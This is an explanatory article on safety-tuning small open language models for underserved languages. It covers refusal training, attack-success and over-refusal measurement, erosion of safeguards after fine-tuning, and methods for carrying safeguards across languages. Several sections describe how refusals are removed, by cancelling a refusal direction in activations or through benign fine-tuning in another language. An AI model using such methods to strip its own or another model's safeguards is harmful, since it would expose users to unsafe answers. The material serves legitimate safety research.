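# Safety tuning of small open language models for underserved languages

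## What these projects are and what safety tuning involves

Safety tuning is the training and filtering developers use to get a language model to decline harmful requests and still answer ordinary ones. Researchers developed most of its methods, datasets and tests in English. Universities, public research centres and volunteer groups that build models for other languages have to adapt that material or make their own, often with few graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used for training) and few native speakers to check the results. Their models are usually open, which means anyone can download the parameters, the numbers a model acquires in training, and run or change them.

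An underserved language has little digital text, few tools or little commercial attention relative to its number of speakers. A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text it has. Icelandic has few speakers and a strong presence on the web, while Saraiki and Kituba have millions of speakers and very little text. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) counted the words available for each language in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages, and sorted languages into four tiers, with boundaries at 5 million, 2 billion and 100 billion words. For Inuktitut, in the lowest tier, *BYOL* did not try to train a language model and instead used a translation system to give access to an English one. Chichewa, one tier up, is a main language of Malawi, where English is official but fewer than 4 percent of people speak it, so an English assistant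 is no substitute for one that works in Chichewa.

Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but together they make up less than 0.5 percent of the documents in FineWeb2, compared with 13 percent for Russian, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). The report sorts African languages into four groups by their readiness for safety work. Any language missing from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark covering 200 languages, is placed in the lowest group, except Nigerian Pidgin. That leaves 58 languages eligible for the three higher groups.

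Different kinds of organisation run these projects. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open model projects, includes Masakhane, a decentralised collective of researchers, linguists and communities working on African languages, and OpenGPT-X, a German consortium of ten partners with funding from the federal economics ministry. Six Polish research institutions built the PLLuM models with funding from Poland's digital ministry (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, *PLLuM*, 2025). *Soro* (2026) presents two Tajik models intended partly for schools; the larger runs on servers in Dushanbe, and the smaller is for rural areas with poor internet. Companies also take part, including Microsoft, where Zamir and colleagues work.

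### What the builders can afford

The most expensive route is to train a model from scratch, which in practice means using a public supercomputer. The Swiss project Apertus used up to 4,096 GPUs to train models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text in 1,811 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that the European Union co-funds, used 1,024 GPUs to train *Prelude 9B* on about 10 trillion tokens. English, mathematics and code make up 80 percent of Prelude's training text, leaving 20 percent for all other languages.

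Few languages have enough text to train a model from scratch. The PLLuM team tried it for Polish with a 7-billion-parameter model and about 180 billion tokens, a large corpus by the standards of most languages. The model wrote grammatical Polish, but it made things up and did badly on benchmarks. The team attributed this to a shortage of text, since developers of English-centred models typically use trillions of tokens. They turned to continued pretraining, which means taking a model someone else has trained and training it further on text in the target language. This takes less computing power, but still a lot. PLLuM ran on two clusters, with 304 and 440 GPUs. The method can also work at a smaller scale. Zamir and colleagues produced 4-billion-parameter Chichewa and Māori models that outscored the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's multilingual open model, in those languages.

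A group with one or two GPUs can still do light fine-tuning, which means briefly training an existing chat model on a few thousand examples. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) used two GPUs and at most 10,000 examples to tune a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese Qwen family to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. A technique called low-rank adaptation makes this possible with so few GPUs. Developers freeze the model's existing parameters, which are stored in large grids of numbers. For each large grid, they train a pair of thin grids and add the pair's product to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a pair of thin grids 16 numbers wide holds 131,072.

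"Small" is used loosely in this field, for the 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model and, at a stretch, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus. At two bytes per parameter, a common setting, the Chichewa model needs 8 gigabytes of memory and Apertus needs 140, which is more than one of the Hausa team's 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. Some projects now offer models at both ends of this range. When CSCS (2026), the Swiss national supercomputing centre, announced Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, it also described 16 compact companion models for people with limited hardware.

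The bigger public projects are still the best place to learn how individual steps work, because their developers document them. The Apertus release includes data scripts, intermediate versions, training code and test suites, and OpenEuroLLM published its training logs. A small group with two GPUs can't repeat a training run that used 4,096, but it can reuse a text filter or a dataset's format.

### The stages of training and where safety enters

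Every chat model begins as a base model, which can only continue a text. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters on large amounts of text so that it gets better at predicting the next token. This stage does not train the model to decline anything, and OpenEuroLLM warns that Prelude, released as a base model, has no refusal behaviour and should not serve as a chatbot without further work. Developers can run a toxicity filter, a rule or classifier that removes abusive or sexual material from the training text, so that the model has less of it to imitate. Groups that do continued pretraining can filter only the text they add, because the first developer's text has already shaped the parameters.

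The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but developers usually score it only on the answer, not the prompt. SFT uses far less data than pretraining. The PLLuM team used 57,940 examples, about 28 million tokens in all. For safety, developers include examples in which someone asks for something harmful and the answer is a refusal. The training data should also include ordinary questions with helpful answers, since a model that sees mostly refusals may learn to refuse far too much.

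Many projects then add preference optimization. For each prompt, the training data contain a preferred answer and a worse one, which in safety work are often a refusal and an answer that complies with a harmful request. The best-known variant is direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage and measure how much each answer's probability has changed relative to the copy. If the refusal has become twice as probable and the harmful answer half as probable, the ratio of their probabilities has grown by a factor of four, and training pushes that factor higher. Because the objective depends only on this relative change, it doesn't reward a refusal for being well written, as Lemofouet and colleagues point out. This is a serious omission in a language the model already writes badly.

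The last opportunity comes at deployment, when developers can add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. A guard needs no change to the main model, so even a group that cannot afford more training can add one. However, someone who downloads an open model and runs it alone gets the refusals it learned in training, which are stored in its parameters, but not the guard.

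### Two error rates

Testers need to measure two kinds of error. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that get an unsafe answer. The over-refusal rate, which some papers call the false refusal or false rejection rate, is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a tester sends a model ten prompts in Chichewa, five harmful (such as a request for help poisoning a neighbour's well) and five harmless (such as a question about keeping a well clean). If the model gives an unsafe answer to one of the five harmful prompts, its attack success rate is 20 percent. If it refuses two of the five harmless ones, its over-refusal rate is 40 percent. A model that refused all ten prompts would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless, with an over-refusal rate of 100 percent. A model that complied with all ten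 would have the reverse rates. A model can therefore have a perfect score on either measure and still be unfit for release.

A model that is safe in English may not be safe in other languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, with 1,400 harmful prompts in each of 12 European languages. The attack success rate averaged 2 percent across the six languages with the most resources and 18 percent across the other six. It was 0.6 percent in English and almost 35 percent in Latvian.

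The Hausa study shows why testers need to measure over-refusal as well as attack success. Lemofouet and colleagues compared five versions of their model. All five refused every one of 500 harmful prompts, but their over-refusal rates on 200 harmless prompts ranged from 9.6 to 40.5 percent. Testers also need to check the quality of the answers, because the version with the lowest over-refusal rate was the untuned model, which could barely produce readable Hausa.

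### How far the research leans towards English

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 113 (78.5 percent) are only in English. Another ten are only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one each. The other 16 combine English with at least one more language. One of those covers 106 languages, but by automatic translation from English; without it, the whole collection covers 31 languages. The purpose of the datasets also makes it harder to train a model, because 112 were made for testing and only six consist of good example conversations for training. The review stops in December 2024, so it misses newer work such as the European dataset by Krasnodębska and colleagues, which has more than 4,000 preference pairs per language.

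Safety research shows the same tilt toward English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 300 safety publications from the main language-processing conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. The gap between the number of English-only papers and the rest grew from 5 in 2020 to 83 in 2024. Even Chinese, a widely studied language, received about a tenth of the attention that English did. Half of the English-only papers did not specify which language was studied, as if results in English applied to language models in general.

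*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review by the same researchers as the Hausa study, began with about 1,500 records from three databases, or about 1,300 without duplicates. An automatic filter cut these to 242, a language model selected 70, and the researchers kept 50. The drop from 1,500 to 50 is not good evidence of how little research exists, because broad searches always return many irrelevant papers and the review considered only studies written in English. Among the 50 studies, benchmarks for African languages were scarcer than those for other multilingual regions, and much of the available test material consisted of translated English prompts, which often miss harms specific to a place.

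A new project will usually lack classifiers, safety data and native-speaker evaluators. The lack of a good classifier affects several stages of the work, because developers use the same kind of tool to clean the pretraining text, guard the finished model and help score its answers. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* (2026), a position paper, argues that such tools remain concentrated in English even at companies that invest in multilingual models, and that safety work in other languages comes later and relies on translated data and fewer human raters.

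Where safety datasets do exist, they can contain less than their publishers claim. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined what 20 datasets offered in Hausa, Swahili and French. Some text that publishers described as the work of native speakers was machine-translated from English. The datasets had no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili.

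The shortage of evaluators is harder to see from outside. Onuoha and colleagues warn that a collection advertising 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain, for one of those languages, only a few hundred machine-translated prompts checked by a single person. With one checker, agreement between annotators can't be measured, so no one can tell how reliable the labels are. The auditors found that dataset makers were least likely to report this agreement for the language with the fewest resources, often because they did not want to expose more people to long hours of abusive text.

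## Choosing a starting model and keeping its safeguards

A project that wants a chat model in its own language can train one from scratch, continue training someone else's base model, or adapt a chat model already trained to refuse harmful requests. Training from scratch lets a team choose every document the model learns from, but the resulting model, like most base models, has not been trained to refuse such requests. A chat model has safeguards, but its developers have usually built them in English, and they can be much weaker in other languages. When Kocoń and colleagues generated new harmful prompts in English and Polish, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model, gave unsafe answers to 0.32 percent of the English prompts and 24.27 percent of the Polish ones.

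Teams also choose a model for reasons unrelated to safety, such as its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Mistral 7B uses about 3.14 tokens per Polish word and 1.88 per English word, which makes Polish slower and more expensive to process. The tokenizer that the PLLuM team built for its from-scratch model used 2.19 tokens per Polish word. The team also tried adding Polish tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, which cut the count from 4.27 to 3.30 per Polish word and left the English count unchanged. But after continued pretraining on 1 billion or 10 billion tokens, the models with the larger vocabulary did worse on benchmarks than models that kept the old vocabulary and trained on the whole corpus. Most underserved languages have less text than that, so the original tokenizer is probably the better choice for them.

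### Starting from a base model

PLLuM's developers continued pretraining base models from Meta and Mistral on Polish text. They used supervised fine-tuning to produce "instruct" models, then preference optimization, which included safety data, to turn those into "chat" models. They tested both kinds of model alongside Meta's and Mistral's own chat models, using 18,656 harmful and 9,724 harmless prompts. The prompts covered 14 kinds of hazard and included Polish slang, dialect and typing errors. The team used Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, to classify answers as safe or unsafe.

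Each cell below gives the attack success rate followed by the over-refusal rate, in percent. The Mistral Nemo and Mixtral rows are for PLLuM's non-commercial versions.

| Model family | Meta's or Mistral's own chat model | PLLuM instruct | PLLuM chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 19.66 / 0.86 | 78.60 / 1.20 | 0.76 / 5.27 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12B | 21.85 / 0.62 | 77.61 / 0.62 | 1.03 / 3.31 |
| Mixtral, 8x7B | 31.86 / 0.59 | 70.63 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 8.69 |
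| Llama 3.1, 70B | 22.27 / 0.36 | 70.69 / 0.36 | 0.79 / 5.22 |

The first two columns of figures compare Meta's chat model with PLLuM's instruct model, which were trained separately from the same base model. Kocoń and colleagues describe the general-purpose chat models as the base of the PLLuM models, but their list of training runs shows that every released PLLuM model started from a base checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters) such as Llama-3.1-8B, not from the chat version. Only Meta's model had been through safety training by the time of the test. PLLuM's attack success rate of 78.60 percent was measured after the model had learned to follow instructions but before its safety training. Training on Polish therefore did not remove Llama's safeguards, because the base model had none.

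A larger model did not make up for the missing training, since the 70-billion-parameter instruct model still gave unsafe answers to 70.69 percent of the harmful prompts. Preference optimization did make up for it, cutting the number of unsafe answers from the 8-billion-parameter model from about 14,700 to about 140. However, it also raised the number of harmless prompts that the model refused from about 120 to about 510. A base model is therefore a reasonable starting point only for a team that can pay for a full round of safety training.

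The PLLuM team experimented with training two chat models further, Llama 3 8B and Mistral Nemo, but built its released models on base checkpoints. The red-teaming table includes neither experiment, so it has no results for a model that had safeguards before it was trained on Polish.

### Starting from a chat model

Researchers measure erosion by testing a chat model before and after training it on harmless text. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, training GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. Both models became less safe, although the developers of these collections had not set out to include anything harmful. In GPT-3.5 Turbo the loss varied between kinds of harm, and longer training did not reliably reduce safety further, probably because an overtrained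 model also gets worse at answering harmful questions. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher attack success rates after training Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on school mathematics, sentiment labelling and code. It treats the loss as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills while learning new ones.

According to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, *Tongue-Tied* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) found that fine-tuning safety-trained models on new languages, including artificial ones, could also make them less safe, even when all the training text was harmless. The paper starts from the idea that a model's latest training objective can override earlier ones, including the objective of refusing harmful requests.

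A much larger experiment had less uniform results. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless English prompts and answers with a language model's help and translated them into eight languages, from Chinese and Spanish to Tagalog and Irish. They fine-tuned six chat models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, on each version. Then they tested the models on 440 harmful prompts, both in English and in the language of the fine-tuning, after native speakers had checked the translations. They report the compliance rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model complies with.

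The safeguards of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 weakened the most. Before fine-tuning, it complied with 30.2 percent of the harmful English prompts. Fine-tuning in English raised this to 65.5 percent, in Portuguese to 72.0 and in Hindi to 76.8. Fine-tuning in Portuguese also raised its compliance with harmful Portuguese prompts from 17.7 to 60.3 percent. In contrast, fine-tuning the smallest Qwen model in Hindi lowered its compliance from 83.2 to 36.5 percent in English and from 42.3 to 4.8 percent in Hindi. This drop is not an improvement, because the model also complied with fewer harmless requests after fine-tuning, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that it was breaking down.

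Whether fine-tuning raises or lowers a model's compliance can depend on the training settings. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 initially complied with 23.0 percent of Hindi prompts. After fine-tuning in Hindi, it complied with 25.3 percent under a mild setting and 13.7 percent under a stronger one. Both settings made it more compliant on English prompts.

The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 is the most worrying case for a small team, because testing only in English would have missed the problem. Fine-tuning in languages other than English generally lowered its compliance with English prompts, but the model tuned in Portuguese complied with Portuguese prompts four times as often as before.

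It is less clear how far these results apply to underserved languages. The developers of all six models advertise support for all nine languages. Irish had the fewest resources, and native speakers judged 17 percent of its sampled training translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2 percent for any other language. In the smallest Gemma and Llama models, compliance rose more in languages with more resources (rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84, over only nine languages). This may be because a model needs to write a language fairly well before it can give a harmful answer in it. If so, some of the danger would appear only as the adaptation succeeds. Continued pretraining on hundreds of millions of words is also a far bigger change than one pass over 1,000 examples. A team that adapts a chat model this way should keep the original and run the same harmful prompts through both models, in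 English and in the target language.

### Whether refusals learned in English carry over

All of this assumes that the chat model starts out somewhat safe in the target language. Researchers disagree about how safe it can be at that point, and part of their disagreement is about what happens inside the model.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text so far into a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Researchers can subtract the average activation for many harmless prompts from the average for many harmful ones, which gives a direction in the space of activations. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction of this kind largely controls refusal, and that cancelling it made the models stop refusing.

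Wang, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that languages in which a model reliably refuses share a refusal direction. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages and calculated the direction from the English prompts. Cancelling it also ended nearly all refusals in the other languages. Directions calculated from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well.

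Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They built a dataset called LoDNA from an English collection of questions that a model should not answer. For each question, native speakers corrected a machine translation and then wrote a localized version that fitted how people in their community would phrase it. The researchers calculated a harmful-minus-harmless direction for each language and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

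retained share = (target direction · English direction) ÷ (English direction · English direction) × 100

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The retained share is 100 percent if the target direction is identical to the English one, zero if the two are at right angles, and negative if the target direction points partly the opposite way.

For Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the retained share was below 10 percent in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. With literal translations, half of the 12 values were negative. Only Swahili in Llama exceeded 10 percent, at 27.3 percent for literal prompts and 27.7 percent for localized ones. Because the measure combines angle and length, and the Swahili direction was only about 0.6 times as long as the English one, Swahili would have scored about 60 percent even if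 the two directions had pointed the same way.

Localizing the prompts made little difference to these figures. Within each language, the directions from literal and localized prompts were almost parallel, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95 (1 means the same direction). In this test, language mattered far more than cultural references.

The link between a low retained share and a low chance of refusal is less certain. Oppong and colleagues also calculated how likely the models were to produce one of several standard refusal phrases, and the average was about 1 percent. But Hausa, which had the weakest match with English overall, had the highest probability of refusal, at 3.6 percent for literal prompts, while none of the other three languages exceeded 0.25 percent. A list of phrases also misses refusals in other words or in the wrong language. The untuned model in the Hausa study described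 earlier gave no unsafe answers, but it could barely write readable Hausa, and unreadable text is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

#### The LSR benchmark

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) measured only behaviour. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, refused about 90 percent of harmful prompts in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. These figures come from 14 prompts per language, so one answer changes a rate by 7 percentage points, and the gap between Yoruba and Igala is about three answers.

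The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of language from that of style, because the English prompts were blunt while the others placed the request in a cultural setting. Faruna detected refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "I cannot", and counted any very short answer as a refusal. A longer refusal written in Igala would therefore count as compliance, which exaggerates the gap.

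Faruna summarises the results in a score called Refusal Centroid Drift, defined as 1 minus the ratio of the refusal rate in the target language to the rate in English. For Igala this gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61, but the published score is 0.55, which is 0.90 minus 0.35. The other three published scores are also differences between the two rates. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure the model's activations. LSR is a reason to test these languages more thoroughly, but it isn't evidence for or against a shared refusal direction.

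#### How far the differences explain the clash

The languages differ greatly. In the set that Wang and colleagues used, only Yoruba is clearly underserved, and their finding held least well there. The models differ less, since Qwen2.5 models appear on both sides of the argument. The biggest difference is in what the researchers measured. Wang and colleagues changed the activations and observed the answers. If a model stops refusing in German when researchers cancel the English direction, its refusals in German depend on that direction. This does not show that a harmful prompt in Twi would activate the direction, which is what Oppong and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues also found that models often separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly outside English.

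In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) combined the two approaches. She repeated the earlier experiments in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. She measured the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse. This rate can be higher than the attack success rate because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless.

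| Language | Compliance, unmodified model (%) | English direction cancelled (%) | English direction added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 1 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 41 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 43 |

In English, the unmodified model complied with 4.9 percent of prompts. The Belarusian results fit the claim of a shared direction. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model already refused few prompts, so the compliance rate after cancelling the direction is hard to interpret by itself. Ivanova therefore calculated each increase in compliance as a share of the largest increase possible. Bashkir compliance rose by 9.8 of a possible 12.1 points, or about 81 percent, so the English direction did affect refusals there. Cancelling the direction calculated from Bashkir or Tajik prompts, however, had no reliable effect in any language, including Bashkir and Tajik.

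Her measurements also show why a low retained share isn't conclusive. At layer 30, where she extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost exactly at right angles to it. By the LoDNA measure, very little of the English signal would remain. Yet adding the English direction cut compliance in Bashkir by more than half. Bashkir matched English best at later layers, around 35 to 40, and Tajik at earlier ones, around 20 to 25. The main LoDNA figures come from layer 16 alone, so they could miss a match at other layers.

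The differences between the studies are large enough to explain most of their disagreement. English safety training creates a direction in the model's activations that can produce refusals in many languages, but harmful prompts in underserved languages often fail to activate it. The evidence still has gaps. Oppong and colleagues did not try adding the English direction in their four languages, and they describe their results as correlations that need such a test. They also point out that tokenizers break Amharic into many small pieces, which may distort the model's activations before refusal is involved. Ivanova tested one model, using machine translations that she checked through her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. Her check was weakest for Bashkir. If a translation garbled a harmful request, the model may have had nothing to refuse, which would inflate the measured compliance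 rate.

For a team choosing a model, how often the unmodified model complies with harmful prompts may matter more than the theory. A team adapting this Qwen model to Belarusian would have refusals worth protecting. In Tajik, the model already complies with 92 percent of harmful prompts, so erosion is a minor concern and the team needs to create safeguards in the language. Kocoń and colleagues found a gap between English and Polish in Llama 3.1, so compliance can need checking even in an official language of the European Union.

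### Transferring safeguards without new safety data

Several techniques promise to carry safeguards from a chat model into a language-adapted one without new examples of refusals. The simplest is weight merging, which means doing arithmetic on the parameters (also called weights) of related models. Zamir and colleagues used it for their Chichewa and Māori models. They started with two versions of Gemma 3, the base model B and Google's chat model C. They trained the base model further on the target language, first with continued pretraining and then with supervised fine-tuning, to get a language expert E. For every parameter they then calculated:

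M = B + α(C − B) + β(E − B)

C − B is everything Google's chat training changed, including whatever it taught the model about refusing. E − B is everything the language training changed. α and β set how much of each change goes into the merged model M. Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.62 in the chat model and 0.44 in the language expert. With α and β both at 1, the merged value is 0.50 + 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.56. Halving β gives 0.59, which is closer to the chat model's 0.62.

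Merging requires no further training, so anyone who can store the three models can try many values of α and β. It also avoids the problem in the PLLuM table, because a team can train its language expert from the base model and take the chat behaviour, including refusals, from the developer's own version.

Zamir and colleagues write that merging preserves the original model's safety behaviour, citing earlier work. Their main result, an average improvement of about 12 percent over multilingual models on 12 benchmarks, does not measure how often the merged models refuse. Refusals are worth testing after a merge because the two sets of changes can conflict where both alter the same parameters, as they will for many, and because lowering α to make room for the language also weakens what the chat training taught. The method needs a base model and a chat model from the same family, with parameters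 that line up. If a team has added tokens to the vocabulary, as PLLuM's developers did in their experiment, some of the grids no longer match in size. The developer taught the refusals in C − B mainly in English. Merging can bring them into the new model, but if harmful prompts in Chichewa did not trigger them before, the arithmetic alone gives no reason to expect that they will afterwards.

Other methods change only the parts of a model that seem to matter for safety. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes three.

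Shin and Hwang (2026) copy whole layers from a safety-trained model for a well-resourced language into a model adapted to an underserved one. They compare activations to find the layers that carry most of the safety-related information. Safety improved on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, and scores on general tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics held up. The two models need the same internal layout, and a transplanted layer will not have had the language training that the layers around it received, so a team would also need to check the quality of the model's writing.

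Liang and colleagues (2026) edit individual weights. Their method, sparse weight editing, is based on the finding that a small share of a model's weights is largely responsible for refusals. They use a formula, rather than a training run, to calculate a linear transformation that moves the activations of harmful prompts in underserved languages towards those that lead to refusals in a well-resourced one. In tests on eight languages with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, attack success rates fell in the underserved languages and general reasoning barely changed. The method can only work if the model's representations distinguish harmful prompts in the target language from harmless ones clearly enough to move them. Ivanova's Bashkir and Tajik results raise doubts about that, because harmful and harmless prompts lay close together in both languages.

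Soteria, by Banerjee and colleagues (2025), adjusts attention heads, the components in each layer that let the model draw on earlier words in a text. It finds the heads that contribute most to harmful answers in a given language and changes only those, which make up a small fraction of the parameters. Banerjee and colleagues report far fewer policy violations with little loss of language quality, including in languages with few resources. A team working in several languages has to select the heads separately for each one. The method also requires a model that produces recognisably harmful answers in the language, and a person or tool that can identify them.

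An independent comparison gives some reason for caution about training-free methods. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the refusal-direction method of Wang and colleagues to Qwen3 8B and tested it in ten languages. With the method, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7 to 23.5 percent on MultiJail and from 22.1 to 22.3 percent on a second set of prompts. In Javanese, the MultiJail rate rose from 19.7 to 28.9 percent. Qin and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they tested only one way of intervening in activations, so a team can't infer from this result how merging or layer transplants would perform. But it does show that a shared refusal direction doesn't guarantee a working safeguard.

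In the same comparison, the original model gave unsafe answers to 94.9 percent of the Swahili prompts in MultiJail. Supervised fine-tuning and six kinds of preference optimization, with training data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, left the rate between 94 and 97 percent. Several of these methods clearly improved safety in Korean and Thai, which were also missing from the training data. Safety training in some languages can help in others, but a team can't assume that its own language will benefit.

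The method Qin and colleagues propose requires training, but nobody has to write refusals. It uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The student receives a harmful prompt only in the target language. The teacher receives the same prompt with the English original and an instruction to reason in English before answering in the target language. Training then adjusts the student to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. The researchers give extra weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student's prediction differs, since these often determine whether the model refuses or complies. They report lower attack success rates than with existing methods, with general abilities intact.

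A small team would still need harmful prompts in both languages and enough computing power to fine-tune the model. The teacher, which is the same model as the student, also has to write its refusals in the target language. If the model writes that language badly, the student would learn to produce badly written refusals.

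## Filtering toxic text out of the training data

A toxicity filter is the earliest safeguard a project can add. Its mistakes are hard to correct later, because the model learns nothing from the documents it removed. This matters even in continued pretraining, where the filter applies only to the added text, because that text may be most of the model's training data in the target language.

All of these filters give each document a score or a yes-or-no label, then remove the documents that fail. They differ in how they produce the score or label and in what they need from the target language, which ranges from a list of web addresses to thousands of labelled documents.

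### Sorting documents by language

Before most filters can run, software has to identify each document's language to choose the right word list or classifier. OpenGPT-X used fastText, a small, fast text classifier, for this when it prepared the training text for Teuken, its 7-billion-parameter model for the 24 official languages of the European Union. FastText gives each document a language label and a confidence score, and the team removed documents that scored below 0.5. In *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family*, Brandizzi and colleagues (2024) examined the documents this rule caught in their curated datasets. Some had conversion errors and were worth removing. Others mixed languages, were in closely related languages such as Croatian and Serbo-Croatian, or were in a low-resource language that fastText had mistaken for another.

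Dropping text with a low language-identification score removes code-mixed text, in which people switch between languages, before anyone has checked whether it is toxic. Lemofouet and colleagues note in their review that people in many African communities normally talk this way. A wrong label with a high score sends the document to a filter for the wrong language, which may miss slurs. The software that OpenGPT-X used for web pages recognises 176 languages, so a page in any other language can only get a wrong label or a low score.

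### Word lists and web-address lists

The simplest filter removes any document that contains a word from a list of slurs and sexual terms, or more than a set number of such words. A native speaker can write a first version of the list in an afternoon, without training data or a GPU.

Whole-word matching works badly in languages where word endings change. The Polish insult *idiota* has 11 distinct forms, including *idiotę*, *idiocie*, *idioci* and *idiotami*, and a list with only the dictionary form misses the other ten. Matching the part they all share, *idio*, would also catch *idiom* and *idiolekt*, which are harmless terms from linguistics. The usual remedy is a lemmatizer, a tool that reduces each word to its dictionary form, but many underserved languages have none. People also misspell insults on purpose to get past moderators, and lemmatizers fail on those misspellings.

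A word list matches a word regardless of who is using it or why. A court judgment that quotes a racist threat contains the same slur as the threat, and so does a post by someone who has reclaimed the word for their own group. Partly for this reason, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes a collection of web text, avoids checking the text of pages for adult content. It cites evidence that the word list behind an older collection, C4, removed legal and medical documents, and a 2021 study by Welbl and colleagues on how classifiers that read the text remove too much text from minorities.

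Instead, they filtered by web address, banning 4.6 million domains and scoring the remaining addresses by checking them for fragments of suspicious words. To choose the fragments, they inspected pages by hand and compared the results with pages that an English toxicity classifier had rated as unusually toxic.

A blocklist of web addresses is a sensible first filter for a small team because it needs almost no resources in the target language and is unaffected by dialect or inflection. But it filters whole sites, so it keeps abusive comments under a newspaper article and removes a sex-education page on a banned domain. It also covers only sites that someone has found, and list-makers are probably less likely to have found sites in a language few of them read.

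### Perplexity scores and the Teuken filter

OpenGPT-X used a list of adult websites in a less direct way. The pipeline behind Teuken includes a small language model trained on adult content from the UT1 blacklist, a public list of websites sorted by category. The software then measures how well this model predicts each new document. The measure is called perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

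Here N is the number of tokens in the document and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If every probability is 1/5, the perplexity is 5, as if the model had been choosing among five equally likely tokens each time, and if every probability is 1/200, it is 200. A low score means the document resembles the adult pages, and Brandizzi and colleagues removed every document that scored below 5.

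This method needs a collection of adult pages in the target language but no labelled harmless text. If the pages are in the wrong language, the filter fails without any visible error. A model trained on French pornography would give Maltese pornography a high perplexity, because it cannot predict Maltese, and the filter would let all of it through. The cut-off of 5 is very low. It will mostly catch highly predictable text, such as repetitive lists of video titles, and may miss erotic prose. Another team can't reuse the number without checking it, because perplexity depends on the model and its tokenizer.

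The other filters in the Teuken pipeline are unrelated to toxicity. They remove pages with fewer than five lines, pages in which more than half the characters are not letters, and pages in which at least half the lines are shorter than 100 characters. All the filters together removed an average of 96.94 percent of web documents, and the share removed as adult content can't be worked out from that figure.

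It is also unclear which languages lost the most. Brandizzi and colleagues calculated an index of disproportionate loss, in which Estonian and Croatian did worst and Danish and English did best. As printed, their formula divides the percentage removed by the number of documents in the language, which should give English, by far the largest, the lowest value. Danish is lower, so the published values must come from a different calculation. Their advice for the smallest languages doesn't depend on the index. They suggest that developers consider skipping filters for Irish and Maltese to avoid losing more text.

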